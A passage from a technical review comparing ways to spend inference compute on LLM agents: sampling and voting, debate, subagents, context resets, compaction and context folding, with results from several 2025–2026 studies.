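But samples from one model share the same training and prompt, so they tend to fail together. Anchan and Sen represent this with a "common shock" in which all the samples copy a single outcome, right or wrong, with probability ρ, and are otherwise independent. If ρ is 0.3, the vote of five fails with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.058, or about 10%. A vote of eleven fails 6.8% of the time. Adding more samples can't bring the failure rate below 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, which is the probability that all the samples copy a wrong outcome.

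A better selector doesn't help with the shared failures, because none of the samples is right. Even with a test suite that always picks out a right answer when there is one, five samples would fail 6% of the time with the common shock, compared with only 0.03% if they were independent.

Measuring the correlation between samples isn't enough to find this floor. For a failure rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, Anchan and Sen's formulas allow a floor anywhere from zero to about 35%. The floor is highest when the model is wrong slightly more than half the time on a third of the questions and nearly always right on the rest. A vote over enough samples would then be wrong on that whole third, much as happened with o4-mini on the hardest moves of Checkers Jumping.

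### More samples or longer thinking

A single agent could also use the extra budget to think for longer. Anchan and Sen compare a vote over N samples, each with a thinking budget b, with one call that has the whole budget, Nb. As N grows, the vote's failure rate approaches a floor set by shared failures, and the single call's approaches a floor set by mistakes that no amount of thinking corrects. If the vote's floor is lower, the vote fails less often than the single call for every large enough N.

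In the example, sampling has an error floor of 6%. It eventually beats an agent whose errors level off at 8% and loses to one whose errors level off at 4%. The result doesn't show which is better at N = 5, when both methods may still be well above their floors.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar reversal in practice. Across four benchmarks and four agent systems, continuing one session often used tokens better at first, but starting independent sessions brought more improvement at larger budgets. A new session is an independent sample, but it also starts with a short context, so the reversal could be due to either.

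### Independence and context length

A shorter context lowers the failure rate of each attempt, while voting leaves that rate unchanged and relies on the samples failing at different times. The two can be combined. If shorter contexts halved the failure rate in the example to 10%, and ρ stayed at 0.3, the floor for voting would fall from 6% to 3%.

The ledger model from the previous section shows how differently subagents and extra samples behave as a task gets longer. The table uses Anchan and Sen's invented values again. "Best of five" means five complete attempts, each in one long context. The comparison assumes that the attempts are independent and that the selector never misses a correct one. Both assumptions favour sampling.

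| Transactions | One attempt | Best of five attempts | One chain, new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 52% | 97% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 25% | 41% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 0.01% | 16% |

At 22 transactions, five attempts do much better than one chain of fresh agents. At 50, the chain does better with a fraction of the compute. Each extra sample has to work through the whole ledger in a growing context, and when a single attempt almost never succeeds, five attempts almost never do either. Running more attempts is therefore the better choice for short tasks, while improving the single attempt is better for long ones.

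### Tang and colleagues' theorem on depth and width

Tang and colleagues proved that a multi-agent system's relative advantage over a single agent grows with a task's depth (its number of steps) and width (how much each step demands). This theorem seems to favour delegation for long tasks, but Anchan and Sen argue that it is about redundancy.

In the theorem, a single agent completes each step with probability σ, so it completes d steps with probability σ^d. In the multi-agent system, N agents each attempt every step, and an aggregator picks a correct answer with probability r whenever there is one. In Anchan and Sen's reading, the system's chance of success is:

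[r(1 − (1 − σ)^N)]^d

If a single agent gets each step right with probability σ = 0.8, it completes a ten-step task 11% of the time. A system of five such agents with a perfect aggregator completes it 99.7% of the time. Depth matters so much because a small advantage at each step compounds over many steps. Width lowers σ, which leaves more errors for the extra answers to correct.

The system draws five samples per step, and the comparison doesn't count the extra compute. Shorter contexts don't contribute, because each worker has the same chance of success at a step as the single agent, however much either has read. The workers also pass nothing to each other. Under the common shock from the earlier example, the system's chance of finishing ten steps drops from 99.7% to about 54%. With equal compute, the single agent could also think five times as long about each step.

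The theorem supports voting at every step, as Meyerson and colleagues did on the Towers of Hanoi, but it can't show that a parent agent should send a search to a subagent.

### Samples, thinking and agents in PACE

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) tries to separate the effects of communication, sampling and thinking. "More samples" means independent calls combined by a fixed rule, such as a vote. "More thinking" means one sequence of calls that reads only its own earlier output. "More agents" means that at least one call reads the output of a different sequence. A parent agent with subagents counts as "more agents" because the parent reads what the subagents return. A set of samples with a judge model also counts, because the judge reads all the samples.

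PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, tracks six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or verifiers. Researchers declare in advance which of these they will match. They can then credit a multi-agent system with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of those resources. They can rule out a gain if a baseline does as well without using more than the multi-agent system.

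Whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, five agents answered a question and then debated it. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%. But a vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used more compute and lowered accuracy.

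Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the method to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. On average, the configurations scored 3.2 percentage points below a single answer and 4.2 points below a baseline with several samples or a matched budget. Of 123 comparisons where the multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, 53 showed no gain once the baseline used several samples. Most of those 53 gains had been small enough to be noise.

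These averages don't describe multi-agent systems in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, one study supplied 180 of the configurations, and the selection was not random. The collection also consists largely of debates and similar setups on reasoning questions, where there is little long context for agents to avoid.

### Debate and split evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a controlled test with Llama 3.1 8B, mostly on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies of the model debated each question for three rounds. The debate used 19,571 tokens, about as many as 22 samples, because the agents read one another's messages. The debate was 56.7% accurate, while a vote of 16 samples was 58.1% accurate and used 13,982 tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from debate being 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better, so the test rules out a large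 benefit from debate but not a small one.

With debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Voting is useful when the answers are independent, and the agents lost some of that independence by reading one another's messages. Replacing those messages with messages about other questions reduced accuracy by only 1.7 points, which suggests that the agents' arguments contributed little.

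Another test gave the agents different information. Each of five agents saw the same four clues, which pointed to the wrong candidate, and two of six other clues, which pointed to the right one. Sampling should do badly here because voting can't supply clues that the voters lack. A vote of 30 samples was right 1.0% of the time, while a debate that used nearly the same number of tokens was right 18.2% of the time.

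Even with communication, accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing. Replacing the real messages with ones from unrelated questions raised accuracy to 24.8%, though it used 48% more tokens. The agents rarely passed on what they knew, and every agent mentioned all its private clues in only 6% of cases. A single call that received all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens.

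The lesson for developers is to avoid dividing information that fits comfortably in one context. The test is less informative about searching a large codebase, where no short prompt contains everything the agent needs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists parallel tools and sandboxed execution, both common in coding subagents, among the possible benefits that PACE did not test.

### An audit in which most frameworks were sampling

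In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six frameworks that design multi-agent systems automatically with a vote of five samples from one model. On tasks including science questions, advanced mathematics, software bugs and web research, the vote did better in most cases, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was advanced mathematics, where some frameworks helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

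Jwalapuram and colleagues found that many of the systems were hardly multi-agent. One framework, AFlow, produced 14 final designs, and seven of them ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In another, DyLAN, the GPT-5 agents agreed immediately on more than 90% of questions. The audit is therefore good evidence against using an elaborate version of sampling, but these frameworks barely tested dividing a task across contexts.

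The researchers then built a task that was well suited to being split into parts. Each problem contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of several investors' purchases and sales. The model has to work out when each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, then say who did so first or last. GPT-5 was right 57.0% of the time with a vote of five samples. The automatic frameworks improved on that by at most 6.0 percentage points.

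An expert design raised GPT-5 to 96.5%. One agent turns the problem into a structured description. For each investor, another agent extracts the relevant prices and transactions, and a third does the calculations from that short extract. A Python program runs these agents and makes the final comparison.

The extra cost can't explain a gain of 39.5 points. Anchan and Sen report costs of about $555 for the expert design and $478 for the vote. That 16% difference would pay for less than one more sample per question. They attribute the improvement to shorter contexts, which is plausible, but a person who understood the task had also worked out the expert design's steps in advance, and ordinary code did the final comparison without error. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts this as unmatched tooling.

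A test of context alone would have given one agent the same list of steps and the same program but left the full price tables in its context. The result shows that a well-planned pipeline can beat five samples by a wide margin at similar cost, but without that test we can't tell how much of the margin comes from separate contexts.

The expert design also needs a capable model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 26.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o improved only from 22.1% to 22.6%. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept making retrieval and calculation errors even on the short extracts, so using them helped it little.

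### Independent agents with a divided budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks with the same tools, prompts and total compute. Multi-agent systems ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, with a central agent directing the others, to 70.0% worse on a planning game. Adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%.

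The study includes something close to an independent-attempts baseline. In its "Independent" architecture, agents work without communicating, and the system combines their outputs. This architecture had the worst result on the planning game, but total compute was fixed, so each agent had only part of the single agent's budget. Best-of-four sampling gives each of its four attempts the full budget, so it uses four times the single agent's compute.

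Kim and colleagues also report that mistakes by independent agents passed unchecked into the final output, while a central agent caught many of them. With a good selector, a mistake in one sample doesn't matter if another sample is right. The poor results of the Independent architecture are thus stronger evidence against dividing a compute budget too finely and checking too little than against sampling as developers normally use it.

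Multi-agent systems don't always lose on planning, either. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that checks each agent's result before other agents can build on it. The system solved 74.4% of a small set of tasks from the same planning game, compared with 60.7% for Codex.

### Coding teams without repeated attempts

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) studies delegation much like that in Claude Code and Codex. A lead agent assigns subtasks to workers, each of which starts with its own context and doesn't see the full task description. In the main benchmark, ProgramBench, the team gets a working program without its source code and has to write a program that behaves the same way.

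Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did better than one Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. Planning was the best use of workers. A team whose workers only explored the original program and reported what they found, while the lead wrote all the code, did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. A Sol lead with planners running on Luna, a cheaper model, achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its added cost. When Luna workers wrote code, the team did worse than a single Sol agent.

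These findings fit the view that subagents are most useful when they do a lot of reading and return a short report. They don't show that subagents are a better use of compute than extra samples, because Samway and colleagues compare each team with one solo agent and deliberately leave the budgets unmatched. With a team's budget, a developer could have run three to seven solo attempts, then used a script to compare each finished program with the original on a range of inputs and keep the closest match.

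### Managed teams against independent agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of delegation against full agentic samples. The test used 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics processors and formalising a mathematical proof. Every agent ran Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours in its own sandbox and could have its work scored at any time. The researchers compared arrangements with the same number of agents and kept the best-scoring result from each.

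In one arrangement, a manager assigned work to nine other agents and collected their reports, essentially as a parent agent does with subagents. Managed teams did worse than the same number of independent agents at every budget on all three reported tasks: locating the source of groundwater contamination, classifying the nodes of a graph, and speeding up a graphics-processor routine. The workers had to wait for the manager, and one worker's discovery could reach another only through the manager.

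Teams of ten that had no manager did much better. They shared a forum where any agent could post what it had tried and how it had scored. The best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average score 27% higher. Agents in all three arrangements had separate context windows, so separate contexts can't explain why the forum teams won and the managed teams lost. The difference was how easily a useful result could get from one context to another.

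Wang, Chen and colleagues also give a formula for how well a team must score to match repeated solo attempts. If solo scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is μ + σa, where a is 0.85 for three attempts, 1.16 for five and 1.35 for seven. A team that costs as much as five solo attempts must therefore raise the average score by 1.16 standard deviations to match the best of those five. By the same rule, the coding teams on ProgramBench, at three to seven times the solo cost, would need to gain 0.85 to 1.35 standard deviations. This is easier when a solo agent's scores vary little, because the required gain is proportional to σ.

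The managed-team result is important evidence against assuming that delegation beats sampling, but it covers only three tasks and one model with 27 billion parameters. Wang, Chen and colleagues matched the number of agents and their running time rather than tokens, and workers waiting for the manager may have used fewer tokens than independent agents. The tasks also favoured sampling, because one agent could attempt the whole problem and an automatic scorer could pick the best attempt.

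None of the studies discussed here compares fresh subagents with full agentic samples on the same tasks using the same number of tokens. A proper test would use one model and one set of tools, give the solo attempts the same total number of tokens as the parent agent and its subagents, and apply the same selector to both. It would also need tasks of different lengths, because under the ledger model, task length determines which approach does better.

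### Choosing between them

Sampling is hard to use when there is no good way to choose an answer. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent sampled several next actions at each step and took the most common one, which can easily lead to a dead end. Ten samples per step raised its success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, but twenty used twice as many tokens and reached only 43.0%.

Extra samples also help little when the model lacks information or a necessary step. *Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (2026) describes a multi-agent system in which one agent retrieves background information for the others. Ten samples from the same small model barely improved on one, even with a selector that always picked the highest-scoring sample. The multi-agent system did better without using more calls, although the retrieved information may explain part of the improvement.

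Delegation can also use up a budget without improving the result. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compares a multi-agent system with a single agent that plans each action and then reviews the plan in the same context. The single agent did better under the same budget limit. The study attributes the multi-agent system's loss either to dividing the work or to its planner not seeing the tool descriptions. Without the limit, the multi-agent system tied with an ordinary single agent, so much of its disadvantage came from using part of a fixed budget for coordination.

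Five full attempts at the settings bug make sense if the code is small and a test can click Save and check the result. If each attempt first has to read 200,000 tokens of logs, the developer pays for that reading five times, and each attempt writes the repair with the logs still in its context. A subagent could read the logs once and return the few relevant lines, and the parent agent could still sample five repairs.

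## Can a single agent gain as much by clearing its own context?

Delegating a subtask adds a second agent, and that agent usually starts with an almost empty context window. A researcher can separate the effects of these two changes by keeping one agent and clearing its context partway through the task. If the single agent then gains as much as a team does, the gain doesn't depend on having a second agent.

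Lyu and colleagues made this comparison in Codex, after measuring how much subagents help. Their tasks take hours because the agent must build a whole program or library from scratch. They drew 30 tasks at random from ProgramBench, where the agent can run the original program, and 30 from NL2Repo, where it gets only a written specification of a Python library. Hidden tests determine the score, so the agent has to judge when it has finished. In one setup, a single agent worked alone. In the other, an extra sentence in the prompt allowed the main agent to use subagents but didn't require it to.

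### A small gain at several times the cost

| Tasks and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost of one agent | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

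Subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. With subagents running on Luna, a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 2 points lower on both sets of tasks than it did alone, and it cost more.

The gains are small compared with the noise. Two GPT-5.6 Sol runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. On 10 of the 30 tasks, the effect of subagents changed sign when the researchers repeated the comparison. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol comes from a single task, on which the lone agent scored 13.0% and the team scored 87.7%.

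### Checking more without subagents

On ProgramBench, subagents helped most with hard tasks, so Lyu and colleagues studied sixteen hard tasks separately. Single agents tended to stop too early. The researchers read 17 GPT-5.6 Sol runs by hand, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. On a task to rebuild a database tool, for example, the agent's checks never connected to a database.

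Subagents mostly added checks. In one round of the random ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 subagents, and only two of them wrote any of the program's code. The others tried out the original program and reported how it behaved.

The researchers then asked a single agent to do this itself. They instructed it to try the original program's commands, options and input formats before writing any code, and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. They call this instruction the probe sentence. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary single agent in percentage points, with the median in brackets.

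| Model | One agent | Gain with subagents | Gain with the probe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 (+4.9) | +6.7 (+1.3) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 (+6.7) | +0.8 (+2.5) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 (+3.1) | −1.5 (−0.8) |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the probe sentence recovered 6.7 of the 8.8 points. It raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. The agent worked in one ordinary session, so this part of the gain didn't require a second agent or a fresh context.

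The median is much lower than the average because nearly all of the gain from the probe sentence came from five tasks. Subagents also raised the score by more than 10 points on each of those five tasks, which fits the idea that both methods worked by adding checks.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that subagents help newer models less because those models already check their work more when they work alone. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent worked for an average of 67 minutes before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But one task, on the networking library quinn, exaggerates the trend. One of GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents wrote a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds, and the team scored 28.4 points lower than the single agent. Without quinn, the three average gains would be about 8.1, 7.1 and 4.9 points. Even with quinn included, the medians don't fall steadily.

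The probe sentence is also useful for few projects, since most have no finished program to copy. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to check every example in the specification instead, and it did worse on all four. The original probe sentence didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol on four ProgramBench tasks in a different harness, DeepSeek's dsh.

### A fresh session and a resumed one

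To test the effect of context, Lyu and colleagues had to keep agents from finishing early. They chose three hard ProgramBench tasks: delta, which displays the differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses style sheets; and solar, a compiler. Whenever an agent stopped, it automatically received a message to continue, for up to 20 hours.

After 8 to 12 hours, the single agent's score was rising only slowly. Lyu and colleagues then continued from its code in two ways. One agent resumed the old session. Another started with an empty conversation and cleared it again every three hours, which they call a chain of fresh sessions. They ran six comparisons, covering all three tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

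The fresh chain was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons. If neither method were better and the comparisons were independent, this would happen one time in 64. The early lead was small with GPT-5.6 Sol, between 0.3 and 0.7 points. By the end, the chain was clearly ahead in only one comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, and the scores in the other five were close.

In that one comparison, the resumed agent had one open item in its notes, syntax highlighting, and checked only that for the first hour. Six hours later, its program still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, then checked a range of options, file differences and display styles. They passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. The code started at 81.8%. At a total cost of $153, the two chains of fresh sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, and the agent that kept its session had reached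 82.5%.

The fresh sessions read notes too, so the old conversation seems a more likely cause of the narrow focus than the files. But a new session is also a new sample, so chance may explain some of the difference. Lyu and colleagues compare the effect to a random restart, which helps a search escape a poor solution that small changes can't improve. They leave the explanation open. A researcher could test the role of chance by resuming the old session several times. If some of the resumed agents also moved on from syntax highlighting, chance would explain part of the difference.

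Lyu and colleagues also gave the stalled code to new sessions in which the main agent could use up to 20 subagents. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, converted from test counts to percentages. Each chain result is the average of two chains of four three-hour sessions.

| Task | Starting code | Fresh chain, 12 hours | New subagents at the chain's cost | New subagents, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
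| delta | 74.7% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| lightningcss | 75.7% | 81.1% | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| solar | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 73.2% |

At equal cost, the subagents did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on the third. All three differences are smaller than the 3 to 8 points that typically separated two runs of the same setup. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the subagents were about 1.5 points behind the chain at equal cost. A single agent that cleared its context therefore did about as well as a team for the same money, though the team finished sooner. The last column overstates the subagents' performance on delta, because it leaves out a second session whose final program didn't build.

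Another test on solar shows how a fresh context can help. An earlier team's main agent had added a check that rejected any program with a line break after a string, and every import line has such a break. It then tested the change with 27 one-line programs, none of which could trigger the fault. The researchers gave this code to two new single agents and two new teams. All four wrote their own multi-line test programs and triggered the fault within 38 minutes. The single agents gained 8.5 points on average and the teams 10.4.

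These results come from one to three runs per setup on three tasks that the researchers chose, so they are better evidence that clearing the context can help than of how often it helps.

### Modular code as a rival explanation

On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, clearing a single agent's context didn't close the whole gap with a team that had used subagents from the beginning. For $260, the team reached 84.0% and a single agent reached 75.2%. Every single-agent run, resumed or fresh, stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team at equal cost.

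Lyu and colleagues suggest that the structure of the code may explain this. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team wrote 22 files, the largest of which held 12% of the lines. A fresh session starts without the old conversation, but it still has to work with the same large file. That file may also have caused the problem in the delta session that didn't build, where the main agent merged a subagent's changes into it and left conflict markers in the code.

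The evidence for this explanation is a pattern across a few tasks. On delta, the single agent kept nearly all its code in one file with both models, and the team finished clearly ahead with both. On lightningcss and solar with GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent split its code into modules, and the gap was small or favored the single agent. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent wrote lightningcss as one file and still finished about level with the team.

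The researchers gave a single agent the team's instructions, which included dividing the program into modules and testing each one, but no subagents. After four hours on delta, this agent averaged 57.6%, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary single agent and 67.9% for the team. The instructions therefore account for at most 3.5 points of the team's 13.8-point lead over the ordinary agent. The researchers didn't test an agent whose only extra instruction was to write modular code.

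Modularity may itself result from delegation. The team's instructions said that two subagents must never write the same file, which practically forces the main agent to divide the program. But newer models divide the program more even when working alone. In the long runs, the single agent's program typically had one file with GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### The replication on Claude Code

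Lyu and colleagues repeated parts of the study on Claude Code with Opus 5.5, with one run per setup and task. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, they lowered the average from 94.4% to 90.5%, almost entirely because of one task where the team of agents left out helper functions that the tests needed.

The single Opus 5.5 agent also stopped early. On atlas, a database tool, it stopped after an hour with 81.7%. It reached 91.1% when the researchers made it continue for four hours, and 91.5% in a separate run with the probe sentence.

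In longer runs, the Opus 5.5 team finished 2.9 points ahead of the single agent on delta and 10.2 ahead on solar, at about twice the cost. The researchers didn't try chains of fresh sessions on Claude Code, so the result about clearing the context comes only from Codex and two closely related models.

### Compaction and resets

Codex compacts long conversations automatically, so the resumed sessions in this study didn't keep their whole history. The study therefore compared an empty conversation with a shortened one. Length may not be the only thing that held the resumed sessions back, since a summary can also pass on an old plan.

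*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with summaries. If a summary gets most things right, the model tends to treat it as complete and not reopen the original files. Any omission then affects the rest of the work. The next compaction summarizes the old summary along with the newer text, so losses can accumulate.

Their method shortens the conversation without rewriting it. When the context reaches a set limit, a program does the following:

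- It keeps the system prompt, the task description and the most recent turns in full.
- It deletes tool results longer than 500 characters and keeps shorter ones.
- It reduces each older tool call to a short signature, such as the tool's name and the file it opened, so that the agent can repeat the call if it needs the result.
- It cuts each older passage of the agent's reasoning to 300 characters.
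- It throws away whatever remained from the previous compaction.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. With its full context, a single Kimi K2.6 agent solved 59.2% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.40. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it solved 55.5% at $0.26 when a model wrote summaries, and 61.4% at $0.19 when the program only cut text. Cutting text beat summaries by about 6 points, which is more than the variation between runs, but its lead of about 2 points over the full context is within that variation.

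With a limit of 8,000 tokens, which was too tight, truncation gave 50.0% and summaries gave 43.0%. So how an agent shortens its context can matter as much as whether it does, and a single agent may lose to a team only because its compaction method is poor.

### Forgetting with the number of agents fixed

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) clear more than the agent's context. At each "forget", they discard the agent's conversation, the scores, and every earlier version of its program except the best. Their main results are for teams of four agents, but one experiment varies forgetting separately for a single agent and for two groups of four.

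The task, from a programming contest, is to draw as many valuable rectangles as possible on a grid of dots. Each agent, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made 30 attempts to improve a program, then 30 more starting from the resulting program, either keeping its context or clearing it first. The table shows how much the best score improved during the second 30 attempts, averaged over three runs.

| Setup | Gain if it continues | Cost | Gain if it forgets | Cost |
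|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Four agents that can read one another's programs | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Clearing its context nearly tripled a single agent's gain at about half the cost. The second row shows that four independent agents, which already have separate context windows, improved hardly more than one agent did when they kept their long histories. Separate contexts helped more when the agents also cleared them.

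Tan and colleagues found that agents make smaller edits and reason less as their sessions grow. On another task, speeding up a program for a simulated processor, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without a new version to test, and these turns used about two thirds of the money. In all but one of them, the agent declared that it had reached a limit. One agent declared this when its program took 1,710 processor cycles, but it later reached 1,644, and a team that periodically cleared its context reached 1,077.

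Forgetting also removed the earlier programs from disk, so the experiment doesn't show that the conversation was the cause. The fixed-number comparison covers one task with three runs per condition, and results varied a lot after forgetting, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points for one agent and 6.9 for the communicating team. The result is in the same direction as that of the fresh chains on delta, though the model and the kind of task were different.

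### Context folding step by step

A reset throws away the agent's history, whereas delegation leaves the parent's history intact. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, get this advantage of delegation within one agent's session. They give the agent two extra tools:

1. The agent works on a task in its main thread until it reaches a subtask that will take many tokens, such as a web search.
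2. It calls "branch" with a short description of the subtask and detailed instructions.
3. It works on the subtask in the branch, where it can still read the main thread. It can't open a further branch from there.
4. It calls "return" with a message describing the outcome.
5. The harness removes the steps inside the branch from the context, and the agent continues in the main thread with only the returned message.

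Suppose the agent opens a branch at step 2 and returns at step 4. At step 5, its context contains all of step 1, the branch call from step 2 and the message from step 4, but nothing in between. In Sun and colleagues' notation, the agent draws its next action from π(· | q, F(τ)), where q is the question, τ is the full history and F is the operation that removes finished branches, while an ordinary agent draws from π(· | q, τ).

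A branch is very similar to a fork that runs while its parent waits, so it starts with its parent's context. But if the agent does most of its reading in branches, the main thread stays short, so each new branch starts with a short context too.

Folding also saves computation. When the agent returns from a branch, the harness restores the cached state from just before the branch, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the main thread.

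Sun and colleagues tested Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on 150 web research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The folding agent had a 32,768-token window and could open ten branches. They compared it with agents that kept everything in context and with one that summarized its context whenever its window filled. They also trained each type by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The table gives the share of tasks solved before and after training.

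| Method | Window (tokens) | Web research | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 32,768 | 28.6% → 44.6% | 43.6% → 48.0% |
| Keep everything | 327,680 | 47.8% → 54.0% | 55.2% → 57.4% |
| Summarize when full | 32,768 | 38.6% → 52.7% | 48.8% → 55.0% |
| Fold | 32,768 | 42.0% → 56.7% | 49.2% → 56.4% |
| Fold, with extra training signals | 32,768 | 42.0% → 62.0% | 49.2% → 58.0% |

Before training, folding did worse than keeping everything in a window ten times as large. When both were trained the same way, their scores were close, and each led on one benchmark. Folding led clearly on web research only when Sun and colleagues added penalties designed for folding. The penalties applied when the model filled the main thread with work that belonged in a branch, strayed from a branch's subtask, or made a failed tool call.

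The folding agent's final lead over the large-window agent is 8 points on web research, or 12 questions out of 150, and less than 1 point on software bugs. The more solid result is that an agent with a small window matched one with a much larger window. After the full training, the main thread on web research averaged 7,752 tokens, although the agent processed more than 100,000 in total. With the same window and ordinary training, folding also beat summarizing on both benchmarks, though by less than 2 points on software bugs. Sun and colleagues argue that a branch ends when a subtask is finished, whereas a full window can force a summary in the middle of one.

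Sun and colleagues acknowledge that folding can count as a multi-agent system in which the main agent creates subagents as needed and waits for each to finish. Even so, folding keeps search results out of the main context without running anything in parallel.

### Recursive language models

Recursive language models are further from the single-agent case. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model that keeps a stack of contexts, called frames, and reads only the one on top. When the model calls itself on a subproblem, it opens a new frame. When it finishes the subproblem, it closes the frame and passes only the answer to the frame below. Unlike in a folding branch, the model can't see the text of the frame below while it works in the new one, so in this respect each call is like a fresh subagent.

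*State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a related system by Zhang and colleagues that keeps a long document outside the model's context. The model uses code to read fragments of the document, calls itself on smaller questions, and adds the answers to a growing record. On OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long texts, the system continued to perform well at one million tokens, while models that read the whole text at once got much worse. This supports dividing up the reading, but it doesn't test a single agent unless all the recursive calls count as the same agent.

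### Several roles in one conversation

A different test keeps the division of labour but removes the separate contexts. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) observe that most multi-agent systems run a single model under several sets of instructions, so one agent could play each role in turn. In their test, a program adds the next role's instructions to the end of a single conversation at every step, and the model answers with everything so far still in its context.

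This provably gives the same distribution of results as running separate agents if tools return the same result for the same input, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and both systems use the same random choices or none. At each step, both systems then draw from the same distribution given the same role instructions and history, so their transcripts have the same distribution too.

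The proof assumes that every agent can read that full history, so it shows that giving agents different names and roles adds nothing by itself. It doesn't cover a subagent that reads only a brief b. Such a subagent draws from p(· | b), and an agent that still has H in its context can't reproduce that distribution.

In the experiments, one agent in one conversation matched the performance of separate agents running the same model, at lower cost, across seven benchmarks that included coding, mathematics, question answering and travel planning. It also matched one automatically designed workflow that combined two models. The main model was GPT-4o-mini, and many of the tasks were short, such as grade-school math problems. On tasks like these, a developer can divide the work into steps without giving each step its own context.

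The cost advantage may not hold for long tasks. Xu and colleagues count only the new tokens at each step, because the model can reuse its cached computation for the rest. But reading cached text still has a cost, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it is the largest expense in long agent sessions.

### What subagents still add

Subagents can finish sooner. On NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47.2% of the hidden tests after five minutes with subagents and 16.9% without. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so subagents can work on passing them in parallel. On ProgramBench, the tests run the complete program, and neither setup had passed any after five minutes. After 20 minutes the single agent was slightly ahead, at 69.4% to 68.9%, because the team's main agent took longer to write the file that connects everything.

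In the long runs, subagents gave broader coverage early on. Lyu and colleagues divided delta's behaviour into 85 features. Within the first hour, the GPT-5.6 Sol team had compared 74 of them with the original program, and the single agent 31. The single agent eventually reached all but five, so for coverage, at least, it mostly needed more time.

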